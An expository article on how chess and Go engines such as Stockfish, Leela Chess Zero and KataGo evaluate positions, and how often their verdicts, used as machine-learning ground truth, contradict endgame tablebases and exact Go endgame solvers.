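# Hidden errors of superhuman game engines used as ground truth

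## What does it mean to treat an engine's verdict as ground truth?

A chess or Go engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. It combines an evaluation function, which assigns a number to a single position, with a search through possible continuations. The leading free engines are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go, and all three are stronger than any human. When a machine-learning experiment needs a correct answer that no human can reliably supply, such as which of thirty legal moves is best, researchers run an engine and record its output as the answer. That output then serves as "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the answers used to judge whether others are right or wrong.

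What the engine returns is an estimate, though, of something that has an exact definition. Chess and Go are finite games without chance or hidden information, so every position has a game-theoretic value: the outcome (win, draw, loss or exact score) if both sides play perfectly. The definition runs backwards from the end of the game. The rules fix the value of a finished game, and the value of any other position is the best that the side to move can reach with one legal move. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the point of view of the side to move, this becomes

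$$V(s) = \max_a \, [-V(T(s,a))]$$

where T(s,a) is the position that results from move a in position s. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. (Strictly, s has to include enough of the game's history to apply the repetition rule, which a bare diagram of the board leaves out.)

The equation for a position's exact value is easy to write down but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, infeasible to compute. Programs therefore stop the recursion at some depth and use an estimate in place of the exact value. Exact values are known only for solved positions. In chess, these are endings with few pieces, which are stored in endgame tablebases. In Go, they are some small boards and specially structured endings. Nobody knows the value of the starting position in full-size chess or Go.

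### How the engines reach a number

Stockfish's search follows the minimax principle. The program tries its own moves, then the replies, and so on down to a set number of half-moves, called the depth. A small neural network scores the position at the end of each line. Working back up, the program gives each earlier position the score of the best move for the side to play, and the score of the starting position is the evaluation. It repeats this at depth 1, 2, 3 and so on until time runs out. Alpha-beta search shortens the work without changing the result. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than another already examined, the program skips the remaining replies to that move.

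The network is kept small to make it fast. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, it needs less than a microsecond per position, and on the fastest hardware Stockfish 18 (2026) searches over 500 million positions a second. The developers estimate that even at millions of positions a second, a full search would reach a depth of only perhaps 8 to 10. So Stockfish also cuts off branches that merely look bad, searches others less deeply, and follows "important" ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. These cuts can change the answer. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 (2022) considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, where the rules usually allow 20 to 40. The developers say this pruning is why Stockfish misses some short forced mates until it reaches a high depth, when plain minimax would have found them sooner.

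Leela Chess Zero and KataGo follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program of 2017, which relies on a much larger network and examines far fewer positions. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gives 80 thousand positions a second in chess, against 70 million for the Stockfish of that year. The network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines them. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, sets out the rule. Each step of the search, a playout, starts at the current position and walks down through the lines examined so far, always taking the move c with the highest

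$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined below that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, N(c) is the number of earlier playouts through it, and ΣN is the total for all the alternatives. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. At the end of the walk, the network evaluates one new position, and the result updates the averages above it. If a good move has a low P(c) and a poor first evaluation, it may never get enough playouts for the search to find out that it is good. Wu noticed this in informal tests, so KataGo's self-play guarantees a minimum number of playouts to any move that the search has tried at the root.

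KataGo started from random play and learned only from games against itself, 4.2 million of them in the 19-day main run that Wu describes. Training teaches the value head to predict the results of those games, and the policy head to predict how the search distributed its playouts among moves. So the value head learns how often this engine wins from a given position against a copy of itself, with between 100 and 1,000 playouts a turn. That win rate is a reasonable approximation of the game-theoretic value, but it is a different quantity. If neither copy ever exploits a weakness, the results will not reveal it. The known example is KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that loop around other stones.

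Engines also differ in the form of their output. A single win or loss per game gives a network little to learn from, so KataGo's network also predicts the final score and the owner of each intersection on the board, and the engine can give its evaluation in points. Leela's networks originally counted a draw as half a win, so a near-certain draw and a volatile position with even chances got similar evaluations. Since July 2019 the networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes.

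The designs of Stockfish and Leela have also become more alike. Stockfish 12 added neural evaluation, and Stockfish 19, the September 2026 version, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. Agreement between Stockfish and Leela is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent engines would be.

With either design, the answer depends on the search budget, which is how much the engine looks ahead, measured in depth, in nodes or visits (positions examined), or in time. It also depends on how that budget is divided among moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran Stockfish 16 in two ways that take about the same time on average. The weaker setting, which produced their labels, gave each legal move a separate 50 milliseconds and reached a rating of 2713 against other programs on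 the chess site Lichess. The other setting gave the whole board 1.5 seconds, which the engine could concentrate on promising moves, and reached 2940.

### From an evaluation to a label

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's searching a neural network can learn to imitate without searching. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each position and every legal move in it, which gave 15.3 billion values for moves. They call the engine an oracle and its values ground truth. Stockfish reports a score in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and they converted it to a percentage with the formula that Lichess publishes:

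$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \cdot \text{centipawns}}}$$

In an invented example, White has three sensible moves, and a researcher counts anything above 60% as a win and anything below 40% as a loss.

| Move | Engine score (centipawns) | Win % | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +152 | 63.6 | win |
| B | +150 | 63.5 | win |
| C | −20 | 48.2 | draw |

This one analysis can supply a best move (A), a class (win) or a number (63.6%). Each conversion adds something that was not in the engine's evaluation. The class depends on the thresholds the researcher chose. The best-move label makes A correct and B wrong because of a difference of two hundredths of a pawn, even though Ruoss and colleagues, who sort percentages into 128 bins, would put both moves in the same bin. When moves tie exactly, they pick one arbitrarily. They also set every forced mate to 100%, so a mate in two ties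 with a mate in twelve.

The percentage is a convention. Stockfish's developers scale the score so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself at a minute a game plus 0.6 seconds a move. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the expected result is about 75%. The Lichess formula converts the same +1.00 to 59%, a mismatch that a user of the site raised in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* On 1 September 2026, as NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records, the developers refitted the scale to data from 2 million recent games, so an old score of 78 centipawns now displays as roughly 100. The engine's play did not change, but the Lichess formula would convert the same evaluation to 57% before that date and 59% after it.

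### What the labels are for

Researchers use engine verdicts despite their errors because many experiments would otherwise have no answer key. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a good test task for research on overseeing AI systems should come from the real world, be too difficult for humans to evaluate directly, and still have some kind of ground truth. The last two requirements are hard to meet together. Board games are unusual because they meet both, or come close.

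In weak-to-strong experiments, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Experimenters measure how far it surpasses this supervisor, often as the share of the accuracy gap that it closes (the performance gap recovered), so they also need better answers than the supervisor gave. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used 50,000 chess puzzles to train the weak models, another 50,000 to train the strong model on the weak model's preferred moves, and 5,000 for the test. *Trust Functions* (2026) also used Lichess puzzles, with a method for selecting the weak labels worth learning from. Its smaller teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, scored only 6.9 on the puzzles, while a Qwen3-14B student scored 39.9 after training on the correct solutions. In four of the eight pairings of teacher and student, training on the selected weak labels did better than training on the correct solutions, so it matters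 a good deal whether the answer key is right.

The supervisors can also be human. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of human games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. Those players can't be relied on to judge which of its moves were better.

### Four kinds of discrepancy

Return to the invented position, keep the engine's output exactly as it is, and vary the truth underneath.

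Suppose first that all three moves lead to a draw with perfect play. Then the class "win" is a wrong value and a label error, because the position's game-theoretic value is a draw. Move A is still a good move, since it keeps the draw. An engine can misjudge a position and still play it correctly because its choice depends only on how it ranks the moves. Adding a pawn to every score in the table would change every numerical label without changing the chosen move.

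Now suppose that B wins and A only draws. The class "win" is correct. The best-move label is an outcome-changing mistake, a move that throws away half a point, and a student model that answers B will lose marks for being right. The margin between the two scores was tiny, which is typical of why such errors are hard to notice: nothing in the engine's output distinguishes this case from the harmless one, in which A and B both win and the engine just had to name one of them. There the label is fine as an example of good play and misleading as an answer key, because a test that accepts only A will count B as an error. (In Go, whether a choice is harmless depends on the question. Two moves may both win the game and differ by three points in the exact score.)

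A game-theoretic value is a win, a draw or a loss, so no single position can show that a percentage strictly between 0 and 100, such as 63.6%, is wrong. One can test its calibration by checking whether results average 63.6% over many positions with that number. That average depends on who plays and how fast. A miscalibrated winning chance, like the gap between 59% and 75% above, may come entirely from the conversion formula, even when the engine ranks every move correctly. Good calibration doesn't guarantee correct values either. An engine that gave every position the average result of all positions would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing moves.

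### Why strength does not certify a position

Playing strength, the usual reason for trusting an engine's labels, is an average over whole games, so an engine can beat everybody and still misjudge individual positions. Elo ratings turn match results into a predicted score, and those results can hide a lot. In the Stockfish developers' own example, a convincing victory of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws corresponds to only about 60 Elo points. Top engines of similar strength draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings. A mistake lowers an engine's rating only if the position arises in play and the opponent exploits the mistake. A dataset may contain many positions that strong engines never reach, and an opponent with the same blind spot will miss the mistake too. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can easily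 check whether a chess program won but cannot check its individual decisions.

Match results can prove that a superhuman engine errs without showing where. Testers play engines in game pairs, two games from the same opening with colours reversed. A perfect player cannot lose a pair, because it will get at least what the opening is worth to White when it plays White, and at least the rest of the point when it plays Black. NextChessMove ran the Stockfish development build of 1 September 2026 against Stockfish 15 for 250 pairs. The new build won 182, tied 63 and lost 5, and came out about 131 Elo points stronger. Barring a crash or a loss on time, it made at least one outcome-changing mistake in each of the five pairs it lost.

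"Superhuman" also describes match results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, superhuman because it won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and reports that KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals even without search. The most recent test against a human came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Lantz explains in *go lives* that this means Black places two stones before White's first move, and that White received only half a point in compensation, compared with about 7.5 in an even game. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that KataGo could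 reportedly consider 26,000 variations in that time.

Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. Before the match, he called an even game against AI currently impossible to win, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times reported that he said afterwards he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with a two-stone handicap.

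The two defeats do not show that any particular KataGo evaluation was wrong. The AI estimate at the start of the third game gave Shin a 99% chance of winning and a lead of 18.5 points. If that was accurate, KataGo started from a lost position and should lose to good enough play. Showing that an evaluation was wrong would require a specific position, KataGo's evaluation of it at a stated search budget, and a proof of its true value. Shin's loss in the first game, after his estimated winning chance briefly passed 99%, does not show that the estimates were wrong either. A player can lose a position that perfect play would win, and Shin made a serious error in the lower-right corner after reaching that estimate.

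## How often do chess engines contradict the endgame tablebases?

Endgame tablebases give the proven value of every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Researchers at the University of Alberta have used them to count mistakes by Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish.

### Working backwards from checkmate

An engine searches forward from a position and estimates the value of the positions where its search stops. A program that generates a tablebase works backward from checkmate. It lists every legal placement of a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook, and marks the positions where the side to move is in checkmate as lost. It then marks a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two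 rules repeatedly, and each pass adds positions one half-move further from mate. When a pass adds nothing new, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them.

Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program must finish the tables for those endings first. Because pawns can promote, it must also finish endings without pawns before endings with one pawn. Skipping steps produces wrong values. Lichess' *Op1*, a blog post of February 2026, gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, which depends on 175 eight-piece endings that promotions can produce. Allowing promotion only to queens would reduce that number to 8, but the table would get some positions wrong, because promotion to a lesser piece is occasionally the only good move.

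The procedure contains no evaluation function and skips no legal reply, so its results are exact: they solve the recursive equation for V(s) instead of approximating it. (The tables ignore castling, which is very rarely still possible with so few pieces.)

Size limits how many pieces the tablebases can cover. The free seven-piece Syzygy tables cover about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof, 2018). Eight pieces allow nearly a hundred times as many positions. In the TalkChess thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), syzygy, who wrote the generator, estimated that the largest pawnless eight-piece tables would need a machine with 37.2 terabytes of shared memory.

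A partial eight-piece set does exist, covering positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. These are only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but, according to Lichess, about half of those that players reach. One comes from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that a single bishop move would have held the draw, and the new table confirms it.

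### Leela with three, four and five pieces

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested version 0.27 of Leela on three endings with three pieces and six with four. They listed all legal positions, counted mirror images once, and kept those where the choice of move can change the result. Leela made one move in each of these 20.7 million positions. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the outcome, so a slow win was as good as a fast one.

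The test used two networks. The strong one, rated 3062 from self-play, was the best of its series up to May 2021. The weak one, rated 1717, had gone through 60 updates since random play. Each network first played the policy head's top-ranked move without search, and then searched with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations (also called playouts). Haque's (2021) master's thesis, which shares the paper's title, *On the Road to Perfection?*, added the five-piece ending of queen and rook against queen. A random 1% sample of that ending yielded 830,716 positions.

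The four-piece percentages below come from adding up the published counts. The five-piece ones are Haque's.

| Simulations per move | Four pieces, weak network | Four pieces, strong network | Queen and rook v. queen, strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes, and searching with 400 simulations eliminated them. With four pieces, better training and search both greatly reduced mistakes, but the weak network with 1,600 simulations still made more than the strong network without search.

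These are small search budgets. AlphaZero, which was reported in 2017 to search 80,000 positions a second, would finish 1,600 simulations in 0.02 seconds. Haque and colleagues kept the budgets low because the test was slow. The queen-against-queen ending alone took 30 days.

Discussing both chess and Go in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues give a clear "no" to the question of whether programs of this type are close to perfect play. For chess, that seems harsh if it is based on the 89 mistakes that remained in 20.6 million four-piece positions at 1,600 simulations. The results with a fifth piece support it better, since the same network made mistakes about 65 times as often with the same number of simulations. But Haque chose that five-piece ending partly because it contains difficult positions, so the extra piece may not be the cause.

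Haque and colleagues grouped positions by "decision depth", which for a won position is the number of half-moves to mate, and for a drawn one the longest mate that a losing move would allow. Without search, the network's error rate depended more on how rare a depth was than on the depth itself. It was high wherever few positions shared a depth, even when the mate was short. A plausible explanation is that few such positions appeared in the network's training data, although nobody counted them. Search corrected most of the mistakes at short depths, and the remaining mistakes were mainly at longer ones. Even without search, though, the network chose a winning first move in the longest win in queen and rook against queen, which takes 131 half-moves.

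### When search replaces a right answer with a wrong one

Leela still got 89 four-piece positions wrong at 1,600 simulations. In 19 of them, the raw network had chosen a correct move, but search replaced it with a wrong one at all three simulation budgets. Haque found 27 more such positions among the roughly 230 remaining mistakes in the five-piece sample.

In one of them, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's move. Advancing the pawn two squares wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy head gave the pawn move 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, so the raw network narrowly ranked the winning move first.

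In AlphaZero-style programs, the policy term in the selection rule shrinks as a move collects simulations, so the choice eventually depends on the value head's evaluations. Here the value head rated the positions just after the pawn move as close to a draw. Its evaluations rose above 0.99, where 1 is a certain win, only many moves later, when both pawns have become queens and White wins the black queen by checking along the first rank. The search chose the draw at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, found these winning positions after about 2,200, and settled on the pawn move at 2,700.

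The delay can be much longer. In one five-piece position, Leela chose a correct move with up to 36 simulations and a wrong one with 37 to 80,187. A researcher who checked the answer by raising the number of simulations from 400 to 800 and then to 1,600 would have got the same drawing move every time.

These counts cover only moves, but evaluations can also be badly wrong. In one position with a pawn against a rook, the value head gave 0.91 to the position after a king move that only draws. Using that number as a label would record a drawn position as a near-certain win. Haque and colleagues left a systematic check of the value head to future work, so the error rate for evaluations used as labels could be quite different from the rates in the table.

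### Stockfish and Leela side by side

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29, the latest versions when they did the work in 2023. They used about 18.4 million won or drawn positions from 17 endings, with a 1% sample for the five-piece endings. Their main results are for the engines without search.

| Ending | True value | Positions | Stockfish 15.1 mistakes | Leela 0.29 mistakes |
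|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. rook | draw | 49,184 | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight v. pawn | draw | 410,661 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Bishop and knight v. pawn | win | 1,208,553 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Rook v. rook | win | 784,918 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Queen and rook v. pawn | draw | 30,495 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| All 17 endings | win | 12.4 million | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All 17 endings | draw | 6.0 million | 1.67% | 1.07% |

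Leela does slightly better in total, but the totals depend heavily on which endings were included. Bishop and knight against pawn makes up 9% of the positions but 29% of Stockfish's mistakes. The drawn positions include 106,040 with a lone bishop or knight against a bare king, where a mistake is impossible because no legal move can lose.

The choice of ending seems to matter more than the number of pieces. Between the four-piece and five-piece endings in this study, Stockfish's overall rate rose only slightly, from 1.48% to 1.63%, while Leela's about doubled, from 0.88% to 1.69%. Haque had found an eightfold rise without search, but tested only one five-piece ending.

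The mistakes also cluster within an ending. With queen and rook against pawn, White was attacking Black's last pawn in 87% of the wins that Stockfish threw away, compared with 57.5% of the wins it handled correctly. These errors are a problem for a dataset because they are not random, so taking more positions of the same type will not average them out.

### What the Stockfish figures measure

Sadmine and colleagues report the 1.47% error rate for a Stockfish "policy", but Stockfish's network has no policy head, and they don't explain how they got a move out of it. Researchers who use Stockfish as an answer key run it with search, so it would be a mistake to quote 1.47% as Stockfish's error rate.

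The strength setting is a further problem. To make the engines comparable, Sadmine and colleagues chose an Elo rating of 2850 for both, the highest that Stockfish's settings then offered. According to Stockfish's documentation, *UCI & Commands*, the rating has an effect only if the user also turns on an option meant to weaken the engine's play, which is off by default. The engine then converts the rating into a skill level, and below the top level it sometimes plays an inferior move by design, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019).

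Sadmine and colleagues do not report whether the strength-limiting option was on. If it was, it may have caused some of the recorded mistakes. If it was off, the 2850 rating setting had no effect, and the two engines were not matched in strength. At full strength, Stockfish 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists.

The limiter also makes the engine analyse several moves in parallel, which weakens its play. In the developers' measurements, collected in Stockfish's *Useful data*, working out the four best lines instead of one lowered Stockfish 15.1's strength by about 199 Elo points at a minute a game. This matters when labels are made by asking the engine for several candidate moves.

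Leela's figures need similar caution. Four endings with four pieces appear in both Alberta studies, and in these the raw network of 2023 made mistakes about four to thirty times as often as the strong network of 2021. The selection of positions can't easily explain this, because Haque and colleagues removed positions in which no mistake is possible, which should have raised the 2021 rate. More likely, the 2023 network was weaker. Leela's version number identifies the search program, and the networks come separately, so "Leela 0.29" doesn't identify the network used.

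Sadmine and colleagues also tested searches of up to 400 nodes, on four sets of positions chosen because the engines had differed there by a statistically significant margin. Both engines made far fewer mistakes with search, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. This is the part of the study closest to how people use engines, but 400 nodes is a very small search for Stockfish, and version 15.1 is several major versions old. The raw-network error rates help identify the kinds of position that cause trouble, but they are of little use for estimating how many labels from a current engine with a normal search budget would be wrong.

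### Engines that look the answer up

An engine may never have to judge these positions itself. If the user downloads the tables and gives Stockfish their location, Stockfish looks up the outcome whenever its search reaches a position they cover. Since version 16, it has marked such wins with a special score of 200.00 pawns for a won table position and slightly less for a position from which its search has found a way to force one.

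An audit with the tablebases enabled would therefore find almost no errors in positions with seven or fewer pieces, but it would not measure the engine's errors in positions with eight or more. In those larger positions, the tablebases help only when the search reaches a position they cover, and the engine otherwise relies on its own evaluation.

Tablebases seem to add very little to Stockfish's playing strength. *Tablebase suggestion* (Jouni and syzygy, 2026) discusses an informal test in which Stockfish without tables played 50,000 games against a copy with six-piece tables, at ten seconds a game plus a tenth of a second a move. The version without tables scored 49.82%, which is within the margin of error of an even result. The copy with tables could hardly go wrong once six pieces were left, so it would have punished frequent mistakes there. Even with a short search, then, Stockfish apparently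 loses few half-points in the endings its games reach. This fits the steep drop in Leela's errors with search. The test is weaker evidence about a dataset of randomly generated endings, most of which would never arise between strong engines.

### The fifty-move rule

An engine can contradict a table without being wrong. Under the rules of chess, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tables ignore this rule and record only whether one side can eventually force mate. For example, revoof describes a seven-piece position in which the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. White wins this position if there is no move limit, but it is a draw in a tournament game. An engine that evaluates it as 0.00 is therefore right about the tournament game, but a comparison with a table that ignores the fifty-move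 rule would count the evaluation as a label error.

The Syzygy tables account for the fifty-move rule, but Stockfish has an option to treat fifty-move draws as wins or losses, so the engine and the table have to follow the same convention before anyone counts disagreements. Each position also has to include the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, because the same diagram can be a win when that count is zero and a draw when it is ninety.

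The rule can also hide failures, because Haque and colleagues accepted any move that kept the win. An engine could pass that test on every move and still draw by shuffling its pieces without making progress. The researchers named this as a question for later work.

### Using only positions with exact labels

Researchers who study only endgames can do without the engine. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, wanted to predict when chess players make mistakes and considered using engine verdicts as the standard. They objected that an engine may rate one move above another even when both lead to the same result, and that there is no clear rule for how large the difference in evaluation must be before the lower-rated move counts as an error. Labels based on engine verdicts would therefore reflect the engine's peculiarities as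 well as the player's mistakes.

They used six-piece tablebases instead and counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the game-theoretic value of the position. From about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and a million games by top players, they extracted every position with at most six pieces in which the side to move was not already lost. This gave 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

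The position predicted errors far better than the players' ratings or the time left. On a balanced set of amateur decisions, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a model given the number of blunders among the available moves and among the opponent's possible replies predicted errors with 75% accuracy. A model given only the players' ratings reached 55%, and one given only the time left reached 53%.

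Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The tablebase labels are exact, so these moves were real blunders. If the labels had come from an engine, the obvious suspicion would be that the engine was wrong and the stronger players were right.

Using tablebases limits a study to positions with few pieces. The elite games supplied, on average, fewer than one usable decision each, all from the endgame. Such a study can't include the crowded middlegames in which most tactical puzzles take place, or the larger fortresses, where a defensive set-up holds against extra material. An engine's or a person's error rate with five pieces on the board may not apply with twenty-five.

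Exact values are also coarse. If two moves both draw but one sets the opponent a much harder problem, a good player will choose that one, but the tablebase rates the moves as equal. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged this and kept the stricter definition. An engine's estimate of the winning chances might separate the two moves, but then the label would again depend on the engine's evaluation.

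## How did strong programs fare against exact solutions in Go, awari and Othello?

Go has no equivalent of the chess tablebases. Its board fills up during the game instead of emptying as a chess board does, so there are far too many late positions to list. Researchers at the University of Alberta therefore tested KataGo on endgames with a special structure that a program can solve exactly. In awari, checkers and Othello, researchers have solved the whole game from its starting position, which allows them to check some earlier beliefs about those games.

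### Solving a Go endgame region by region

Late in a game of Go, most stones are safe, meaning the opponent can no longer capture them. These stones form walls that divide the unsettled points into separate regions, so a move in one region doesn't affect the others.

An ordinary search does not benefit from this independence. Players can switch regions at every turn, so the search has to consider the same local moves in every possible order, and 15 moves can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 1999) reported that alpha-beta search was already impractical with about 15 moves left. Müller's solver, which treats the regions separately, handled endgames more than 60 moves long.

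The solver starts by identifying the safe stones and the territory they enclose. In each remaining region it works out every sequence of local moves, including those in which one player moves twice in a row because the other has played elsewhere, and counts the points at the end of each. From these results it builds a combinatorial game value for the region:

$$C(p) = \{\,C(b_1), \dots, C(b_n) \mid C(w_1), \dots, C(w_m)\,\}$$

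Here b₁ to bₙ are the local positions that Black can reach from p in one move, and w₁ to wₘ are those that White can reach. The value records what each player could turn the region into. The value of a settled region is a number of points, positive if it favours Black.

In an invented endgame with two regions, Black is to move and White leads by 4.5 points on the rest of the board.

- Region A is {3 | 0}. Black can capture something for 3 points, or White can save it and leave nothing.
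- Region B is {{6 | 2} | 0}. White can close it and leave nothing. If Black moves first, a second Black move would make 6 points, while a White answer would hold Black to 2.

The capture in A secures more points at once. But White then closes B, and Black ends with 3 points and loses by 1.5. If Black starts in B, White's best reply is to stop the threat, which leaves Black with 2 points there and time to capture in A as well. Black makes 5 points and wins by half a point. (If White ignores the threat and plays in A, Black makes 6.)

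The solver can find the move in B without playing out the combinations. It calculates each move's incentive, which is the value of the region after the move minus its value before. Incentives include all the follow-up moves, so they aren't plain numbers, and sometimes two can't be ranked because each is better than the other in some situations. If one move's incentive beats all the others, that move is optimal and the solver plays it. In the example, this is the move in B. If several incentives can't be ranked, the solver runs a minimax search on those moves alone.

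### KataGo on endgames won by half a point

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used this solver to check KataGo's answers. The hardest test was a set of 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go* (1994). White moves first in every problem and, with perfect play, wins by half a point. These problems are difficult for people too. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, recounts that Berlekamp once set up a plausible endgame and beat a Japanese champion, then swapped colours and beat him again from the same position.

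The second set contains versions of the same problems modified so that a program can prove the walls safe, with the local values unchanged. For the third set, called "perfect games", the solver played nine of the modified problems to the end, which gave 126 positions. The fourth set comes from problem C.11, a full-size board with 29 unsettled regions. Turning some of them into settled territory and then playing on perfectly gave 371 easier positions.

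Husna and Müller ran KataGo 1.12.4 with a strong network of 18 blocks of layers, among the strongest available in October 2022, and a weak network of 6 blocks. They averaged the results of five runs and counted a move as correct if it was one of the solver's optimal moves.

| Set | Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
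| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Most of the 44 original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves, whereas positions in the two easier sets often have four to ten. A player who understood the positions poorly would therefore do much better on the easier sets, so the 99.7% figure is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

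Results also varied between runs. The strong network without search solved an average of 12.8 of the 22 original problems, so at least one answer changed even though the network and the position stayed the same. Husna reports that the success rate varied by 20% to 30%. With 22 problems, each one is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between 73.6% and 77.3% is too small to support much of a conclusion.

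Some of the raw network's mistakes were large. In the modified problem C.22, it gave a losing move a probability 49 percentage points higher than the only winning move. Husna and Müller found mistakes even in some simple endgames, particularly those with long corridors in which several moves have similar values. There, KataGo often makes a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best move, much like starting in region A in the example above.

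Husna and Müller also tested whether KataGo finds the move with the best incentive when a single best incentive exists. With the strong network and 100 visits, it chose an optimal move in all 345 such positions from the C.11 subsets, but the one with the best incentive in only 73.8% of them. A locally inferior move can still lead to the best final score if the rest of the board makes up for it. They suspect that KataGo looks for any win and has not learned the small differences between moves. Its moves in these positions would be good labels for "a move that wins", but would mislead someone who wanted to know which local move is worth the most.

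Matches are a harder test, because White has to keep finding good moves until the end. KataGo played White against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions and kept the win in 109, or 90.8%. The solver, playing White from the same positions, won all 120. The search budget is uncertain, because the conference paper gives 500 visits a move, while the thesis and the talk by Haque and colleagues give 100. The result fits the earlier 98.3% fairly well. If mistakes were independent, a player who gets 98.3% of moves right would have about a 91% chance of making five or six in a row without a mistake. But the 120 positions come from only nine problems, and many differ by just a move or two, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 120 independent games.

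KataGo also won all 333 matches it played as White from the C.11 subsets. When it played Black, the losing side, from one of these positions, it made an error that let the solver win by 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

### When more search did not help

The usual way to check a doubtful engine evaluation is to let the engine search longer. Husna and Müller doubled the search budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems, roughly what the strong network scored with no search.

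The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as search increased. Some of the fall may be noise, because there were few problems and results varied between runs, and Husna and Müller suggest that in several of these endgames KataGo finds a correct move largely by chance. But even if the fall is noise, a thousandfold increase in search did not reliably make KataGo more accurate. It also raised the time needed to analyse the 126 perfect-game positions from about a minute, at 100 visits each, to nearly five hours, at 102,400.

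In the original problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. The strong network gave K1 a probability of 10%, less than it gave the losing moves J13 (35%), E5 (17%) and F11 (11%). As the search grew, the evaluation of K1 rose and then fell. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11. KataGo still did not choose K1 when Husna and Müller extended the search beyond 200,000 visits. Its estimated winning chance for each of these moves stayed below 40%. In the talk, Haque and colleagues put the figures at 30% to 34%, but the correct figure for K1 is 100%. Anyone using this analysis as an answer key would record the wrong move and mark a won position as a probable loss.

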